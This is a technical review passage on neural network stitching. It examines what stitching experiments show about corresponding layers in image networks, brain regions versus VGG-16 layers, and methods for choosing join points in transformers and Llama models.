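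The CIFAR-10 experiments used pairs of ResNet-18s at three widths, a ResNet with 164 layers, a five-layer convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. Error rose by at most about three percentage points wherever the networks were stitched, and pairs trained on non-overlapping sets of images gave similar results. On ImageNet, stitching the early layers of ResNet-50s that had learned their features without labels into a conventionally trained ResNet-50 raised error by at most about five percentage points.

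The finding of connectivity is only that these stitched networks work, so the mismatched-depth results do not contradict it. The conclusion that the networks have essentially the same representation at each layer is less certain, because many stitches between mismatched depths score just as well.

Same-depth stitching can also hide a shift between two networks. Suppose $B$ finishes each processing step one block earlier than $A$, so that $B$'s block 3 does what $A$'s block 4 does. Stitching $B$'s block 3 into $A$'s position 3 is then functionally a backward stitch, and it should succeed. The shift would appear only when $A$'s block 3 feeds $B$'s position 3, because that stitch skips a step.

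Stitching in both orders at every position guards against a hidden shift if forward stitches fail in these networks. Bansal and colleagues did this for two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one of which had learned its features without labels, using SimCLR. The stitches worked in both orders, so a large shift is unlikely for that pair. A shift too small to harm a forward stitch would still go unnoticed.

Their second claim was that better networks learn better versions of the same features. They trained ResNet-18s on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images. Replacing the early layers of the network trained on 10,000 images with those of the network trained on 25,000 made it more accurate. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but early layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one.

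These results could also arise because the better network is further along in its processing at the same block. Feeding its block 4 output into the weaker network's position 4 would then resemble backward stitching, which often leaves accuracy unchanged and sometimes raises it slightly. At the last position, an improvement is nearly guaranteed, because the connector can overwrite the receiver's classifier and read the answer from the better sender.

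To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could compare each layer of the better network with every layer of the weaker one, using stitching in both directions and a measure that does not use labels. If the better network has better versions of the same features, each of its layers should best match the layer at the same depth in the weaker network. If it is further along at a given depth, the best match should be a deeper layer. CKA and stitching already give different results here, with CKA as low as 0 at some layers between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images. Bansal and colleagues took this as a weakness of CKA, which counts differences that do not matter for the task.

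Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from objects and others on partly random labels, then stitched them at matching depths into a normal CIFAR-10 network. The first half of the layers worked about as well as the normal network's own, but later layers did not. The later failures show that the test can distinguish networks, but the early successes are weaker evidence that the layers are similar, since untrained networks also do well at the earliest positions.

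Bansal and colleagues used the stitching scores to pick out layers that seemed to need little data. They trained those layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within about two or three percentage points of the original's. This result doesn't depend on whether the chosen layers have counterparts elsewhere, because they tested the prediction directly.

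### Brain regions and network layers

When people recognise an object, signals pass through the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas such as V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists have often reported that early areas correspond to early layers of image networks and late areas to late layers. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a common test is to find the layers that best explain activity in each area and check whether those layers get deeper from V1 to IT.

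The strength of this ordering depends on the network. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured it in 29 trained image networks by predicting brain activity from the networks' activations and vice versa. The networks that were better at recognising images had less brain-like orderings.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a stricter test that amounts to stitching with the brain as the sender. They reasoned that if a region corresponds to a layer, its activity should be able to replace that layer's activation and still lead the network to the right answer. Let $r(x)$ be the recording from one region while the subject views image $x$, and let $g$ be VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. For each layer $j$, they fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the layer's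 activation from the recording, and then ran the rest of the network:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(W r(x)\big), \qquad W = \arg\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_x \big\|W r(x) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The connector was trained by direct matching, so it never learned from labels. The study used three existing sets of recordings. It fitted each map on seven-eighths of the images and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every image had been tested.

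| Data | Recordings | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD5000 | Brain scans (fMRI) of three people | 1,916, from 958 classes | How well the network's output separates the classes |
| Generic Object Decoding | Brain scans (fMRI) of people | 1,200, from 150 classes | Same |
| Macaque recordings | Electrodes in V4 and IT of two monkeys | 3,200, of 64 objects | Difference from the network's output on the image itself |

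For the monkeys, they used a different score, the KL divergence, because the objects did not match VGG-16's classes. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical.

In all three datasets, every brain region drove the later layers best, even V1, which is usually matched with early layers. Standard classifiers trained directly on the brain scans did no better than chance, so the frozen layers of VGG-16 contributed something that the classifiers could not learn from the small datasets. The linear map also worked for image classes that Sexton and Love had left out when fitting it.

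Using a standard method that predicts each electrode's firing from a layer's activations, Sexton and Love reproduced the earlier finding in the monkey data that early layers match early brain areas and late layers match late ones. They proposed that most activity in an early area reflects simple properties of the image, while a smaller part carries information about the object sent back from later areas. The timing of the recordings supported this. In raw firing rates, earlier activity in V4 first helped to predict later activity in IT, but when they measured how well each area's activity could drive a late layer, the influence first ran from IT to V4.

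The brain recordings worked best at late receiver positions, where most sender layers of a small ResNet fail, so these results don't resemble the triangle. This is probably because receiver positions need different amounts of detail. VGG-16's first layers output 64 channels on a 64×64 grid, or 262,144 numbers, and a brain scan cannot supply that much detail. A late layer needs little more than a signal that favors the right class. Noisy recordings might therefore work best at late layers whichever layer the brain region resembles.

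Sexton and Love anticipated this objection and gave three answers:

- **Data quality:** They argued that a recording too poor to drive an early layer cannot support a claim that the region corresponds to that layer.
- **Noise:** They added strong random noise to different layers of VGG-16 and measured the disturbance at its last convolutional layer. Noise added early did less damage there than noise added just before it, so errors did not seem to grow on the way through.
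- **Pixels as sender:** They replaced the brain data with a compressed version of the images themselves, 1,200 numbers per image. This sender worked best at the earliest layers.

The pixel test is the most convincing of these because it shows that the method can favour early layers, but the pixel data had none of the noise of a brain scan. The noise test is weaker evidence because random noise differs from unit to unit, so later layers can average much of it away. But when a recording lacks some information, the linear map gets many units wrong in the same way, and averaging does not remove that error. The argument about data quality is right about recordings but not necessarily about the region itself, because a poor recording of V1 could fail to drive an early layer even if V1 holds everything that layer needs.

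A better control would replace the V1 scans with an early layer from a separately trained VGG-16. The experimenter would reduce that layer to as many numbers as a scan of V1 provides, add noise until it was as unreliable as the scan, and apply the same method. If the layer also worked best as input to late layers, the brain results would be little evidence of which depth V1 corresponds to. If it worked best as input to early layers, the low quality of the scans would no longer explain the V1 results.

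There is better support for the claim that every brain region holds object information that a linear map can deliver to a late layer. This claim needs stitching in only one direction, and the connectors were trained without labels. When Sexton and Love trained the map on labels instead, accuracy was lower but the pattern across layers was the same. The claim that V1 corresponds to a late layer also needs evidence from the other direction. An experimenter cannot replace V1 with a network layer and test whether the subject still recognises objects, so the closest available test is to predict brain activity from the layers. That test gives the traditional ordering, so the two directions currently disagree.

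### Choosing where to join assembled networks

Engineers use stitching to build networks of intermediate size from existing ones, so that an app, for example, can run a larger or smaller model depending on the device. The joined layers need not correspond, as long as the stitched network performs well for the compute it uses.

*Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) uses two rules to choose joins. The "nearest stitching" rule allows joins only between models next to each other in size, such as the tiny and small versions of DeiT, a Vision Transformer, or the small and base versions. The other rule pairs layers by position. If two models have the same number of blocks, each block feeds the block at the same position in the other model or a neighbouring one. If the lengths differ, each block of the shorter model pairs with several in the longer one. In Swin, another family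 of vision transformers, the third stage has six blocks in the tiny version and 18 in the small version, so each block in the tiny version pairs with three in the small version.

The nearest-stitching limit reduced the number of DeiT networks to train from 732 to 71, counting the three originals. The smaller model always supplied the early layers, since the reverse gave less stable results. Pan and colleagues started each connector from the least-squares solution and then trained all the weights, including those of the original models, for 50 epochs. Training only the connectors worked well for some joins but not others.

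The layers were not frozen, so retraining could have compensated for a poor match. The accuracy of these networks is therefore weak evidence that the joined layers were alike before retraining.

In one comparison, Pan and colleagues trained the base version of DeiT with a method that prepares a network for missing blocks, then deleted half of its 12 blocks without adding a connector. The intact network scored 81.4% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 72.7% when they deleted every other block, 52.7% when they deleted the last six, and 0.2% when they deleted the first six. The smallest drop came from spreading the gaps evenly, as matching by relative depth would. This suggests that relative depth is a sensible default in this model, but does not show that it gives the best match for each layer.

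#### Relative depth in medical networks

Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, joined networks that two hospitals or research groups had trained on separate medical images. The groups could exchange trained models but not patient data. The networks had parallel branches, so Guijt and colleagues could not simply count layers. They defined the progress of a layer $v$ as

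$$p(v) = \frac{d(\text{input}, v)}{d(\text{input}, v) + d(v, \text{output})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the longest path between two points. A layer with 12 steps before it and 8 after it has a progress of 0.6. The score for pairing layers $a$ and $b$ is

$$1 - c\,\big(p(a) - p(b)\big)^2,$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1, plus a bonus for pairing points where branches split or merge. An algorithm then chose the set of pairs with the highest total.

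The penalty for unequal depth is mild. With $c = 1$, a pair whose progress differs by 0.1 loses 0.01, and one that differs by 0.5 still adds 0.75 to the total. The formula therefore spreads joins along the networks without requiring equal depth. The algorithm also had to keep the pairs in order, because connectors ran in both directions and a crossing pair could have created a loop. The network couldn't run with a loop, so the order of the pairs isn't evidence that trained networks share an order.

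Guijt and colleagues trained the connectors without labels, averaged each connector's output with the activation it would otherwise have replaced, and compared different positions for the connectors. The best position overall was about 60.7% of the way along the network, and most nearby positions also worked well. Joins at the first 20 positions generally did not help, and the last position was consistently the worst. Later joins did not improve results on CVC-ClinicDB, a set of polyp images and one of the four datasets.

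This optimum concerns where to combine two networks. It does not test whether layers should be paired by relative depth, because the two networks had nearly identical architectures and the algorithm paired their layers mostly one to one. Testing that would require holding the sender's layer fixed and moving the receiver's layer several positions either way.

#### Matching by predicted labels

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, replaced both of Pan and colleagues' rules with a score. They trained a linear classifier on the activations after every block of each network, and compared the classifiers' predictions. Let $P_i^f(x)$ be the class probabilities predicted from block $i$ of the sender and $P_j^g(x)$ those from block $j$ of the receiver. The score for a join is

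$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i^f(x)\,\|\,P_j^g(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_j^g(x)\,\|\,P_{j+1}^g(x)\big)},$$

and lower is better. The numerator is small if the two blocks lead to similar predictions. The denominator is large if the receiver's next block changes the prediction a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues took as a sign that this block can absorb a mismatch. They could score every pair without training a single connector, and then trained only the most promising joins at each level of computing cost.

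Their networks were up to 1.21 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than Pan and colleagues' with the same computation, or equally accurate with 1.33 times less. They summarised each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against computation. When they kept the networks fixed, their score changed only which layers were chosen.

| Family and networks joined | Layers paired by position | Layers chosen by KL score |
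|---|---|---|
| DeiT, same networks for both methods | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Swin, same networks for both methods | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| Swin, with networks also chosen by KL divergence | – | 0.895 |

For Swin, selecting joins by score connected the tiny version directly to the base version, skipping the small one. This accounts for most of the 0.06 gain, since better layer choices alone added only 0.007. Of the 38 joins selected by score between the original Swin networks, 28 were the same as those selected by position. Matching layers by position was therefore nearly as good as the more elaborate method, at least after 50 epochs of further training.

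Sanyal and colleagues also reported that the score's correlation with the accuracy lost by stitching was 0.84 on the Swin family, against 0.28 for CKA. When they trained the classifiers on shuffled labels, the correlation fell to 0.19. The score therefore depends on label information, so it doesn't provide the label-free evidence needed to claim that layers correspond. They also reported that the score recovered 88.9% of a set of good joins between Swin's tiny and base versions, against 5.5% for CKA. But they had chosen that set by position, so this test is circular in the same way as the layer identification test.

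In the heatmaps for Swin and DeiT, KL divergence is lowest near equal depth. This is weaker evidence of corresponding layers than it looks, because part of the pattern follows from the way classifiers improve with depth. In both networks, predictions go from vague in early layers to confident in late ones, so layers at similar depths will tend to agree.

KL divergence also penalises a sender that is too deep about as much as one that is too shallow. If a late layer's classifier gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.91 and the rest 0.01 each, while an early layer's classifier gives every class 0.1, the divergence is 1.80 from late to early and 1.85 from early to late. Label-trained stitching in small ResNets, by contrast, usually succeeds from late to early and fails from early to late.

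The disagreement is sharpest for the join from the last block of one network to the first block of another. Sanyal and colleagues found that this join had one of the highest divergences and concluded that the blocks are poorly compatible. Hernandez and colleagues found that the same join lost only a few points of accuracy in small ResNets. Sanyal and colleagues had a good reason to avoid it anyway, because it runs nearly all of both networks and so takes more computation. But the divergence alone is not enough evidence that the stitch would fail. Training connectors for a sample of such joins, with the original layers frozen, would test whether the score predicts compatibility or mainly favors efficient networks.

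### Mapping between language models of different depth

Language models from one family often differ in depth, so a researcher mapping activations between them must choose which layers to pair. Sanyal and colleagues tried their score on the one-billion- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, which have 16 and 28 layers. That gives 448 possible joins from the smaller model to the larger. Matching by relative depth would pair layer 8 of the smaller with layer 14 of the larger, since both are halfway through.

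They compared their choice with ESTA, an earlier method that picks the joining point from the number of layers. They scored each pair using linear classifiers trained to predict the next token from each layer, and chose the join with the lowest score. They then trained the stitched models for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on the rest. They measured overlap with reference answers in single words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of words (ROUGE-2).

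| Size of stitched model | How they chose the join | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | Layer count (ESTA) | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| 1.4 billion | KL score | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| 2.7 billion | Layer count (ESTA) | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| 2.6 billion | KL score | 0.645 | 0.379 |

The models chosen by the KL score did slightly better despite being smaller. However, the gains were at most 0.033, measured on one benchmark without error estimates, and word overlap is a rough guide to whether an answer is true. Testing only four stitched models out of hundreds of possible joins also does not establish whether the chosen join is much better than its neighbours or practically tied with them.

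Within a single language model, swapping neighbouring middle layers usually changes little, and Belrose and colleagues could apply a connector trained for one layer to nearby layers with only a modest loss. These results make it more likely that, between models, a broad group of layer pairs would score about equally well. If so, relative depth would be good enough for choosing where to join two models, and the exact location of the best pair would mean little.

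As with back-patching, searching over all pairs would make the top-scoring pair look better than it is. If all 448 pairs were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one percentage point, the highest score would typically be about three points above the average. The researcher would therefore need to retest the top-scoring pair on new questions.

Testing whether the layers have counterparts requires the full 16×28 matrix in both directions, with both models frozen. Training each connector to reproduce the receiver's own activations, or its next-token probabilities, would avoid relying on the benchmark's answers. Reporting how many pairs fall within the margin of error of the best one would show how clearly it stands out. If only one or two do, and the same pairs perform best in both directions, the layers have counterparts in a sense that matters for mapping activations.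 If dozens do, the models may share only a rough order of processing.
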